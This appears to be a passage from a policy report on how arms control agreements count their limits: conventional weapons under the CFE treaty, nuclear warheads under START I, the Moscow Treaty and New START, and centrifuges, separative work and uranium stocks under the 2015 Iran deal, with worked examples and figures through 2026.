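| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
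| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The Pact had to give up 34,665 items and NATO 12,914. (NATO's members had chosen national limits that added up to slightly less than the alliance was allowed.)

No party could give up tanks to get more aircraft, so the negotiators never had to decide how many tanks an aircraft was worth. Countries in the same alliance could redistribute their shares of a ceiling on 90 days' notice, as long as their combined total stayed within the ceiling.

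Other limits covered where weapons were kept and how ready they were for use. Each alliance could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units, with no more than 7,500 of those in a central zone around Germany. Any tanks not in active units had to be kept in fenced storage sites, and a country normally had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out.

### What made a tank a tank

The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has "a 360-degree traverse gun of at least 75 millimeters calibre", which in practice means a gun in a fully rotating turret. New wheeled vehicles also count if they meet the other criteria. Artillery consists of guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers "with a calibre of 100 millimeters and above".

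Unladen weight leaves out fuel, ammunition, the crew and removable reactive armour, much as standard displacement left out a warship's fuel. But under the naval treaties every extra ton used up part of a ceiling, while under CFE a 20-tonne tank and a 60-tonne tank each counted as one tank. Most battle tanks weighed more than twice the threshold, so their exact weight did not affect the count and nobody had a reason to misstate it.

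The treaty had a second category to cover any vehicle designed to fall just below the threshold for a tank. A vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a 75-millimetre gun counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it did not fit another definition, and each alliance could have only 1,500 of these among its 30,000 armoured combat vehicles. Artillery had no second category, so the treaty would not have counted a 98-millimetre mortar.

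Personnel carriers were harder to identify. Armies used the same vehicle bodies for many other jobs, and the American M-113 alone had 21 "look-alikes", which resembled the troop carrier but could not hold an infantry squad. The treaty required countries to report look-alikes but did not limit them. A protocol named the existing types in every category, more than 240 in all, so an inspector could usually recognise the model instead of measuring the vehicle.

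The two sides argued longest about aircraft. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Eastern states wanted to count aircraft by mission, which would have excluded defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. The Soviet Union had also moved 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. NATO replied that changing a fighter's insignia did not change what it could attack. As late as September 1990, James Baker, the American Secretary of State, suggested that the treaty might have to leave aircraft out. The final definition mostly followed NATO's approach, but a separate political declaration let each alliance have 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the ceiling, with no more than 400 for one country.

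### Every item counts as one

Every item that met a treaty definition counted as one, apart from a few exemptions such as museum pieces and weapons still in the factory. An American M-47, a tank from the early 1950s, counted the same toward the ceiling as the newest tank in Europe.

Alliances could cut numbers while losing less strength by passing modern tanks between members and destroying older ones. In an invented example, two allies each have a ceiling of 1,000 tanks. Country D has 1,300 modern tanks, which a weighted index rates at 1.20 each. Country R has 600 tanks rated 1.00 and 400 old ones rated 0.60. D must either destroy 300 tanks or give them to R, which then destroys 300 of its old tanks to stay at its ceiling. The alliance loses 360 points on the index if D destroys its own tanks, but only 180 if it gives them to R.

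| | Country D | Country R | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,300 tanks, 1,560 points | 1,000 tanks, 840 points | 2,300 tanks, 2,400 points |
| D destroys 300 tanks | 1,000 tanks, 1,200 points | 1,000 tanks, 840 points | 2,000 tanks, 2,040 points |
| D gives 300 to R | 1,000 tanks, 1,200 points | 1,000 tanks, 1,020 points | 2,000 tanks, 2,220 points |

The two countries end up with 2,000 tanks either way. If D destroys its surplus, their combined score falls by 15 per cent, but if it gives the tanks away, the score falls by half as much. In the second case, R's force improves by 21 per cent although it has no more tanks than before.

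NATO members transferred weapons to one another on a large scale, a practice the alliance called "cascading". The Federation of American Scientists records transfers of 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. The United States supplied 1,994 of the tanks, Germany 287 and the Netherlands 169. Turkey received 1,017 tanks and Greece 840. The stated purposes included modernising the alliance's weapons and sparing donors the cost of destroying the ones they gave away. The United States initially had to cut 1,898 tanks but destroyed only 639, all M-47s.

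Greece and Turkey were allies but also rivals. In October 1993, Lord Kennet asked the British government what limits applied to sending them offensive weapons, and the minister answered that the transfers had to fit within the CFE ceilings (Hansard, 1993). Those ceilings limited the number of tanks each country could have, but not their quality.

### The weapons destroyed

Despite the transfers, states destroyed a great many weapons under the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* counts more than 52,000 items destroyed or otherwise removed from service between 1992 and 2008. Zellner and Dunay, in *When the Past Meets the Future*, put the total at 58,000, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) puts it at about 60,000 by the mid-1990s. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty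 on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives a range of 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the period covered.

Between July 1992 and November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia reduced its holdings west of the Urals by 17,431 items, or 41 per cent. Germany, which had inherited the East German army's equipment, cut 13,701, or 61 per cent.

Inspectors had the right to watch countries destroy their tanks. To destroy a tank by cutting, a country had to sever the gun tube, the breech ring, part of the gun mount and the hull in specified places. Most countries used torches, but Poland dropped an eight-ton wrecking ball on its tanks. Tanks destroyed in these ways are hard to restore, whereas a government can call discharged soldiers back to their units.

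Disputes about numbers also became much smaller. In Vienna the two alliances had disagreed about some 150,000 Eastern soldiers. After the CFE reductions ended in November 1995, Armenia and Azerbaijan were over their limits for armoured combat vehicles, but everyone could see the excess from their own declared figures, which was 65 vehicles for Armenia and 615 for Azerbaijan.

### Was it reasonable to ignore quality?

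Counting a new tank and an old one as equal is inaccurate, but a weighted ceiling would have required 22 governments to agree on values for more than 240 types of weapon. It would also have made inspection harder. Under the simple rule, inspectors could walk round a base and compare what they saw with a list, but checking a tank's armour or fire control would have required much closer access. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties carried out about 6,000 inspections up to 2008.

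The size of the cuts also made quality less important. The Pact had to cut its tanks from 33,191 to 20,000, so its average tank would have had to become 66 per cent better for the force to keep its old weighted score. Karber's figures imply that the average Pact tank improved by about 12 per cent between 1965 and 1977. At that rate, the Pact would have needed more than half a century to make up the loss. *CFE and Military Stability in Europe* concludes that neither side could have mounted a surprise attack while keeping to the treaty's limits.

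That is a reasonable conclusion about the arithmetic, but the treaty was not the only reason a surprise attack was unlikely. The Pact was already falling apart in 1990, and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, argues that such steep Soviet cuts would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

The main objection to the simple count is that it ignored how accurate the shells were. Suppose two armies have 100 guns each and so count equally under the treaty. The first needs 50 unguided shells to destroy a typical target, and the second needs two guided ones. A large artillery shell weighs about 45 kg, so the first army has to bring up about 2,250 kg of shells for each target and the second only about 90 kg. The second army can destroy 25 times as many targets with the same number of shells, or the same number of targets with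 far fewer supply trucks.

The treaty also did not count most of the sensors that find targets. Its definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so a large armed drone arguably counts, but a drone designed only for reconnaissance does not. Ships, and the aircraft and missiles they carried, were also exempt. Soviet officers resented this because NATO was stronger at sea. The treaty did limit one kind of supporting equipment, armoured vehicles that lay bridges. Each alliance could have no more than 740 of them in active units, probably because an attacker needs them to get tanks across rivers quickly.

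Graef thinks any future agreement will have to cover long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems, since both have become important for surprise attacks. A count of tanks and guns was therefore incomplete, but the older weapons still matter. When Italy suspended the treaty in 2023, it described the war in Ukraine as being fought with "the very conventional forces that the treaty aims to constrain", according to Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty.

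### The treaty after the Warsaw Pact

The treaty's division into two alliances became outdated sooner than its unit of account. By January 2007, six former Pact countries or their successors had joined NATO and brought their shares of the Eastern ceilings with them. The limits for NATO members in the treaty totaled 101,697 items, compared with an original total of 78,800 for each alliance. These members held 61,281 items, so the limits no longer required them to cut anything. Russia held 23,266 against a limit of 28,216.

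The treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, not for the eight successor states that divided the Soviet Union's allowance among themselves in 1992. It therefore did not promise Ukraine equality with Russia.

In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the alliance ceilings with national ones and to limit the ground equipment on each country's territory, whoever owned it. NATO members refused to ratify the revised treaty until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova as it had promised, and the revision never took effect. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007. It left the treaty on 7 November 2023, citing NATO's enlargement among its reasons, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend their participation.

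Most of the remaining parties followed. Belarus and Moldova gave notice of full suspension in June 2024, and Kazakhstan did so in December 2025. Ukraine's foreign ministry announced a suspension in July 2025, as Frolova reported in *Ukraine Withdraws From CFE Arms Treaty Amid Shift in Defense Strategy* (2025). The Verdragenbank record lists no notice from Armenia or Azerbaijan.

Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. The treaty still exists in law, because suspension does not end a treaty, and the German Federal Foreign Office says that Germany intends to keep to its national ceilings. But Russia shows no interest in a replacement. On 5 December 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil quoted Yulia Zhdanova, Russia's delegate in Vienna, as ruling out talks with the West on conventional arms until the causes of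 Europe's security crisis are addressed (*Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas*).

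## Deployed and stored nuclear weapons, 1991–2026

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. Only about 4,012 of these were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest were in storage or awaiting dismantlement. A treaty can limit the deployed warheads, which a state could use soonest, or every warhead that exists. Deployed warheads are easier to check, but a state that has agreed to limit them can later bring others out of storage. (A limit on AI chips in use would raise the same problem with chips held in reserve.)

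### Spare missiles

Launcher ceilings left a similar gap, because a state could own more missiles than launchers. Spare missiles matter less for silos, because reloading a silo takes time and heavy equipment, and the enemy already knows where it is. A mobile launcher could reload at a hidden site and fire again.

The START I treaty text published by the US State Department allowed each side 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare mobile launchers, but set no overall limit on spares for silos or submarines. A silo base could keep only two spare missiles of each type, or four if it had fewer sets of loading equipment. The treaty also banned systems for rapid reloading.

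Most Soviet land-based missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and satellite images could not show whether a canister held a real missile or a training model. Under the treaty, the parties therefore presumed that a canister held a missile once it left the plant where workers had loaded it. Training models were exempt, but according to the official commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a party whose canister was found at an undeclared site might have to invite the other side to examine it.

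### Taking warheads off missiles

START I also let a party reduce the number of warheads attributed to a type of missile, a practice known as downloading. The party got credit for removing warheads without having to scrap the missile. But the missile could still lift its old load, so the other side had to worry that the party would put the warheads back.

The treaty dealt with this worry by restricting the practice:

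- Each side could claim credit for at most 1,250 removed warheads at any one time. Reducing all 500 American Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of these.
- For most types, a party could subtract no more than four warheads per missile. If it subtracted more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one.
- A party that had downloaded a type in this way could not give a new type of land-based missile more warheads than its most reduced land-based missile. The same rule applied at sea.
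- Heavy missiles such as the SS-18, which had the most lifting power to spare, could not be downloaded at all.

The Soviet Union said in late 1990 that it had reduced its SS-N-18 submarine missiles from seven warheads to three and destroyed all the seven-warhead platforms. The United States agreed to count three warheads per missile, but the four removed from each missile still used up part of the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

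START II, which was signed in 1993 but never took effect, would have relied more heavily on downloading. According to a US government account hosted by FAS, it would have let Russia download 105 of its 170 SS-19s and the United States download some or all of its Minuteman IIIs and Trident submarine missiles.

### Three ways to count

START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type, even if it carried fewer. The Moscow Treaty, the next to take effect, dropped this rule without an agreed replacement. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed it on 24 May 2002, promising to reduce each country's strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Arms Control*, 2003). The United States said it would count "operationally deployed" warheads, meaning those on missiles in their launchers and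 those loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares. Russia never accepted this as a common definition. The treaty had no inspections of its own and did not require either side to destroy anything it removed.

New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), signed in 2010, returned to an agreed counting rule. It counted the re-entry vehicles "emplaced on" each deployed missile, so a missile with room for eight warheads but carrying four counted as four. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end after the host had covered them to hide their design. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries carried out 328 inspections before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

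Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead. American policy at the time relied on the old argument that bombers posed no first-strike threat, and on the further argument that few or none were loaded on an ordinary day. But empty bombers could equally well have counted as zero, so one per bomber was a convention.

The treaty had three ceilings for each side:

| What New START limited | Ceiling |
|---|---|
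| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 |
| Deployed and nondeployed launchers and bombers | 800 |

### The same force under each rule

Suppose a country has 40 heavy land-based missiles. START I attributes ten warheads to each, but each now carries five. The country also has 100 submarine missiles, each with eight attributed warheads but only four actual ones. Its 20 bombers can carry long-range cruise missiles, and their base holds 160 nuclear warheads for them. Another 500 warheads of various types are in a central depot.

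START I, with the American rule of ten warheads per cruise missile bomber, gives a total of 400 + 800 + 200 = 1,400. The American reading of the Moscow Treaty gives 200 + 400 + 160 = 760, and New START gives 200 + 400 + 20 = 620. The table also shows what happens if the owner takes warheads out of the depot.

| Counting rule | At the start | If 100 depot warheads go to the bomber base | If all 500 go onto missiles instead |
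|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Moscow Treaty, American reading | 760 | 860 | 1,260 |
| New START | 620 | 620 | 1,120 |
| Every warhead | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1,260 |

The START I total is higher than the number of warheads the country owns because it includes empty places on missiles. Filling those places doesn't change the total, since the treaty already counts them. The country could lower the total to 1,000 by formally downloading its submarine missiles to four warheads each, but it would have to destroy 100 platforms. The New START total more accurately reflects the missiles as they are today. However, New START had no platform rule, so the country could keep the old platforms and put the warheads back.

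The heavy missiles in this example resemble Russia's SS-18s, of which about 40 remain. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia removed some of each missile's ten warheads to stay within New START.

### Why New START capped spare launchers

During the New START talks, each side worried that the other might suddenly expand its deployed force. The ceiling of 800 reduced that risk by limiting the empty silos and submarine tubes that a country could fill. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists 450 US silos, 280 submarine tubes and 60 nuclear bombers. Of these 790, 663 were deployed, and the other 127 were 50 empty silos, 60 empty tubes and 17 bombers. Without the ceiling, the United States could have kept many more undeployed silos, tubes and bombers.

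The ceiling did not restrict empty warhead places on missiles already in their launchers. A limit on stored warheads would have restricted how many of those places could be filled, but the United States wanted its reserve as insurance. If one type of warhead or missile developed a fault, it could load more warheads on other missiles. A limit on launchers was also far easier to check, since satellites can photograph silos and submarines but not the contents of a bunker.

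### Warheads in store and how fast they could return

These estimates for early 2026 come from the two papers by Kristensen and colleagues. Strategic warheads are for long-range weapons and nonstrategic ones for shorter-range weapons.

| Warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, strategic | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Deployed, nonstrategic (bombs in Europe) | 100 | – |
| Stored | 1,930 | 2,604 |
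| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| All warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Of Russia's stored warheads, about 810 are strategic and 1,794 nonstrategic.

The deployed figures include weapons stored at bomber bases, so they are higher than the treaty's count. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on missiles. Adding one for each of its 43 deployed bombers gives 1,413, close to the 1,419 it declared in May 2023 for 1 March 2023. Russia last declared 1,549, in September 2022. The current estimate of warheads on its missiles alone is 1,596, slightly over the old limit, but outside estimates are not precise enough to show a breach of that size. The US State Department could conclude only that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

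Knox estimated how many warheads each side could add to its existing forces, using figures from 2025:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber bases | 480 | 386 | weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 950 | 352 | months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 376 | years |
| Total | 1,830 | 1,114 | |

Both totals are probably too high. FAS's *The Aftermath* gives 400 to 500 as the more realistic American figure for submarines. Fully loading every missile would leave commanders unable to fire just a few warheads at a time. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that some Minuteman IIIs would also need new platforms before they could carry more than one warhead. If Russia has 810 strategic warheads in storage, as the newer estimate suggests, it would be limited to an increase of about 45 per cent unless it built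 more. Kristensen and colleagues also cite an older estimate of up to 60 per cent, but that would take nearly 1,080 warheads.

American debate has often focused on Russian reloading. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told Congress in February 2026 that she feared Russia would reload rapidly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*. On these estimates the United States has the larger reserve of strategic warheads, but Russia may be better placed in a long arms race. Russia is believed to have the industry to process thousands of warheads a year, while the United States is far behind on its plan to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030.

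### Counting every warhead

Under a limit on all warheads, reloading stored warheads would not change the total. The limit would also cover Russia's nonstrategic weapons, which no treaty has limited by number of warheads. When the US Senate approved New START, it insisted that the government seek a further agreement on those weapons.

In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension of New START if Russia would freeze its whole stock of warheads and accept new verification. Russia said it would commit to a one-year freeze if the United States added no further conditions. The Americans wanted a way to verify the freeze, and the talks failed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in early 2021 without a freeze.

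The United States has an interest in this unit of account. Under an equal ceiling of 3,500 warheads in each country's military stockpile, the United States would have to remove 200 and Russia 900. A ceiling on deployed strategic warheads treats the two countries much more evenly and does not limit the larger American strategic reserve.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether retired warheads count. Russia's stockpile is 700 warheads larger than that of the United States, but its lead shrinks to 378 if retired warheads are included. A country could meet a ceiling that excludes retired warheads by relabelling some of its warheads as retired. If the ceiling includes them, compliance would depend on how quickly they are dismantled, and the United States dismantled only 69 warheads in 2023.

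Stored warheads are also harder to inspect. An inspector can count the objects on a deployed missile, and the owner has little reason to add dummies because each would be counted as a warhead. The incentive reverses when a country has to show that it has destroyed warheads, because it could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would then need to confirm that each object was genuine, perhaps by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

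Inspectors would also have to look for warheads left off the declared list. A deployed missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle, but a warhead can be stored in any secure building. Counting the launchers of nonstrategic weapons would not solve this problem, because nearly all the Russian launchers can also fire conventional weapons.

FAS considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon. One of its researchers has proposed an agreement that would count missile launchers and bombers. States would verify it mainly by satellite, and each side would help the other to see its forces. Launchers and bombers may be the most that governments can check without inspectors, but counting them would again leave it uncertain how many warheads each missile carries.

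### Since New START expired

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Axios reported that day that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said "I know of no such agreement", RFE/RL reported.

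The United States objected partly to what New START had counted. The day after the treaty expired, DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that it had covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and none of China's (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He wanted a new agreement to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. He also noted that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed that stance for the end of the limits, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire*, 2026).

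By the spring Russia had indicated that it intended to stay within the old limits for the time being, but neither side has inspectors to confirm what the other is doing. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

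Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump still wants a treaty that includes China. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads, which gives China little reason to accept limits. A freeze on all three stockpiles would hold China to about a seventh of Russia's total. An equal ceiling of 1,000 would let China add almost 400 warheads, but the United States and Russia would each have to cut their stockpiles by more than 70 per cent.

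## Centrifuges, enrichment capacity and uranium stocks in the Iran deal, 2013–2026

Iran had no nuclear weapons to count when it began serious talks with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in 2013. The six powers wanted to keep it some distance from a first bomb. Western governments measured that distance by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and they wanted it to be at least a year. Inspectors cannot measure breakout time directly, so the deal of July 2015 limited centrifuges and uranium instead.

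### Separative work

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier molecules towards the wall. One stream comes out slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, plants link many of them into cascades.

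A centrifuge's output in kilograms is a poor measure of its work, because the output depends on what goes in and how far the plant enriches it. FAS's *Separation Theory* credits the physicist Paul Dirac with the solution in 1941. He gave each kilogram of gas a value that depends on x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the gas approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed:

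SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and the result is in separative work units (SWU). The feed must equal the product plus the waste, both in total uranium and in uranium-235 (MIT, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work*, 2001).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. It needs 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg, so the work is

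1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

By the usual convention, one bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 SWU a year. The 5,060 IR-1s that the deal let Iran use would do about 4,550 SWU a year, so they would need 14 months to produce enough for one bomb.

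Iran could produce enough material for a bomb faster if it started with low-enriched uranium, which FPRI (2015), an American foreign policy institute, calls "stored enrichment work", a phrase from two Princeton physicists. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes only 4.7 SWU per kilogram, but it removes nearly nine tenths of the material. A plant that starts with 740 kg of this uranium (1,100 kg as hexafluoride) needs only 1,900 more SWU for a bomb, which the same 5,060 machines could supply in five months.

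The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of that weight, so the limit allowed 203 kg of uranium containing 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount needed for one bomb. Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium for the rest. Starting with this stock would have cut the time needed to produce enough for a bomb from 14 months to a little under 12.

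### Machines, capacity or months

The interim agreement of November 2013 envisaged a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits" (Arms Control Association, *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*) but did not specify what would be counted toward those limits. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association, and had been running about 10,000 of them, according to the news agency IPS.

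Iran based its case on its need for reactor fuel. In July 2014 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the West wanted to hold Iran to 10,000 SWU when his officials said it needed 190,000. USIP's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) also quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, as saying that Iran defined its needs in SWU, not machines. He put the requirement at about 60,000 centrifuges if each did 3 SWU a year, 19,000 at 10 SWU, and fewer than 10,000 at 24 SWU. Iran had already installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but nearly all were IR-1s. A report in the Lincoln Daily News gave Khamenei's figure as 190,000 machines, which is correct only if each does 1 SWU a year.

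Many outsiders thought 190,000 SWU was too high. IPS reported that it was nearly twice what independent experts thought the Bushehr power reactor required. But even a modest civilian requirement is very large by military standards. The Washington Institute puts the enrichment work in a reactor's fuel at 120,000 SWU, and a plant that could do this much work every year could instead make enough weapon-grade uranium for 22 bombs. Both sides could therefore agree on how to calculate SWU and still be far apart on the limit, because Iran based it on the needs of one reactor while the West wanted capacity low enough to keep Iran a year away from a single bomb.

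American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, to be a year, and they converted that goal into a number of centrifuges. According to FPRI, they first proposed 1,500 IR-1s, but by early 2015 were widely reported to have accepted between 4,000 and 6,500. With all the low-enriched uranium it could use, Iran would have needed about 17 months with 1,500 machines but less than four with 6,500. The larger number was therefore compatible with the one-year goal only if Iran gave up most of its stock.

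FPRI cites another institute's calculation that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year. The simple formula gives about eight months if the 500 kg is uranium hexafluoride. Estimates vary because analysts make different assumptions about how well the centrifuges run and how long Iran would take to rearrange them.

A ceiling in SWU would have adjusted the machine count for quality, much as effective compute adjusts computing capacity for the efficiency of algorithms. The National Interest's *A Solution for the Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Puzzle* proposed limiting total capacity while Iran replaced its IR-1s with a smaller number of better machines. About 455 machines of 10 SWU would have matched the 5,060 IR-1s. Inspectors could count machines without an agreed figure for the capacity of each, but a SWU ceiling would have depended on that figure,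 and the two sides disagreed about it for the IR-1. The Washington Institute reports that American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran 0.66. A ceiling of 4,550 SWU would have allowed about 5,060 IR-1s by the lower American figure and 6,900 by the Iranian one.

### How the limits of 2015 fitted together

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) allowed Iran 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment at Natanz for ten years. For fifteen years, it limited the enrichment level to 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. It states none of its enrichment ceilings in SWU or months. The table starts from these limits and changes one thing at a time. Its times are based on Iran starting immediately and its cascades working efficiently, so the real times would be longer.

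| Iran's position | Time to one bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent | nearly 12 months |
| The same stock, but 19,000 IR-1s | 3 months |
| The same stock, but 5,060 machines of 10 SWU each | 1 month |
| 5,060 IR-1s, but 1,100 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent | 5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg, but enriched to 60 per cent | 10 days |

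Each of these changes would have defeated the goal without breaching the other limits, so the deal needed all of the limits and several further rules to protect them.

Iran had to put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could take one out only to replace a broken machine of the same type, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if its spares fell to 500 or fewer. It could test some advanced models in small numbers, but for ten years it had to remix the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that the tests produced no enriched uranium. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at Fordow, a plant deep underground, where Iran could not keep or enrich any uranium for fifteen years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the total number of installed machines at 6,104.

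The stock limit also covered uranium in other chemical forms, since Iran could otherwise have converted hexafluoride to oxide and later back again. Finished fuel made in Iran was exempt only if experts agreed that Iran could not readily reconvert it. According to the Center, Iran's stock had been about 10,000 kg. If it had all been hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent, it would have been enough feed for nine bombs.

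### Better machines and a 60 per cent stock

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, as the Arms Control Association notes in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. It installed advanced centrifuges and in 2021 started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

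The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). About 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten. By the same formula, enriching 42 kg from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 126 SWU, which means Iran had already done almost 98 per cent of the enrichment work.

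Advanced centrifuges also reduced what a new deal could achieve. In 2015 it was enough to cut the number of machines and ship out the uranium stock. *Coming Up Short*, a post on the blog strategicsimplicity, estimates that if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, its breakout time would still be only six or seven months, because it could install advanced machines so quickly. The estimate assumes that Iran has the machines at hand, but nobody outside Iran knows how many it has in storage, and attacks have damaged the factories that make them.

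The American demand for no enrichment at all would set a ceiling of zero, which is easy to check at a known site because any working centrifuge would violate it. But the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025) called that aim unnecessary and unrealistic, and by the blog's figures, it would not have restored the one-year margin either.

### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout calculations assume that Iran would enrich uranium at its known plants. Critics of the 2015 deal thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant, and it had built Fordow in secret. The calculations also leave out the time Iran would then need to turn the uranium gas into metal, build a working device and find a way to deliver it. FPRI complained that the American government was unwilling to demand full disclosure of Iran's past weapons research, without which outsiders could not judge how long those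 steps would take.

Omitting secret sites can make Iran look further from a bomb than it is, while omitting the work of building the weapon makes it look closer. The second omission is easier to defend, because the months spent enriching may be the last in which other governments can intervene. After that, a few dozen kilograms of uranium metal can go to a workshop that no inspector or bomber will find.

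Defenders of the deal could answer the first objection by pointing to its other provisions. Inspectors were to monitor Iran's centrifuge rotor tubes for twenty years and its uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five. A secret plant would have needed an unmonitored supply of both. If the IAEA requested access to a suspected undeclared site, Iran could dispute the request for at most 24 days before it had to resolve the concern. The deal also banned work useful for designing a weapon, such as computer simulations of nuclear explosions, though inspectors would have had little chance of detecting them.

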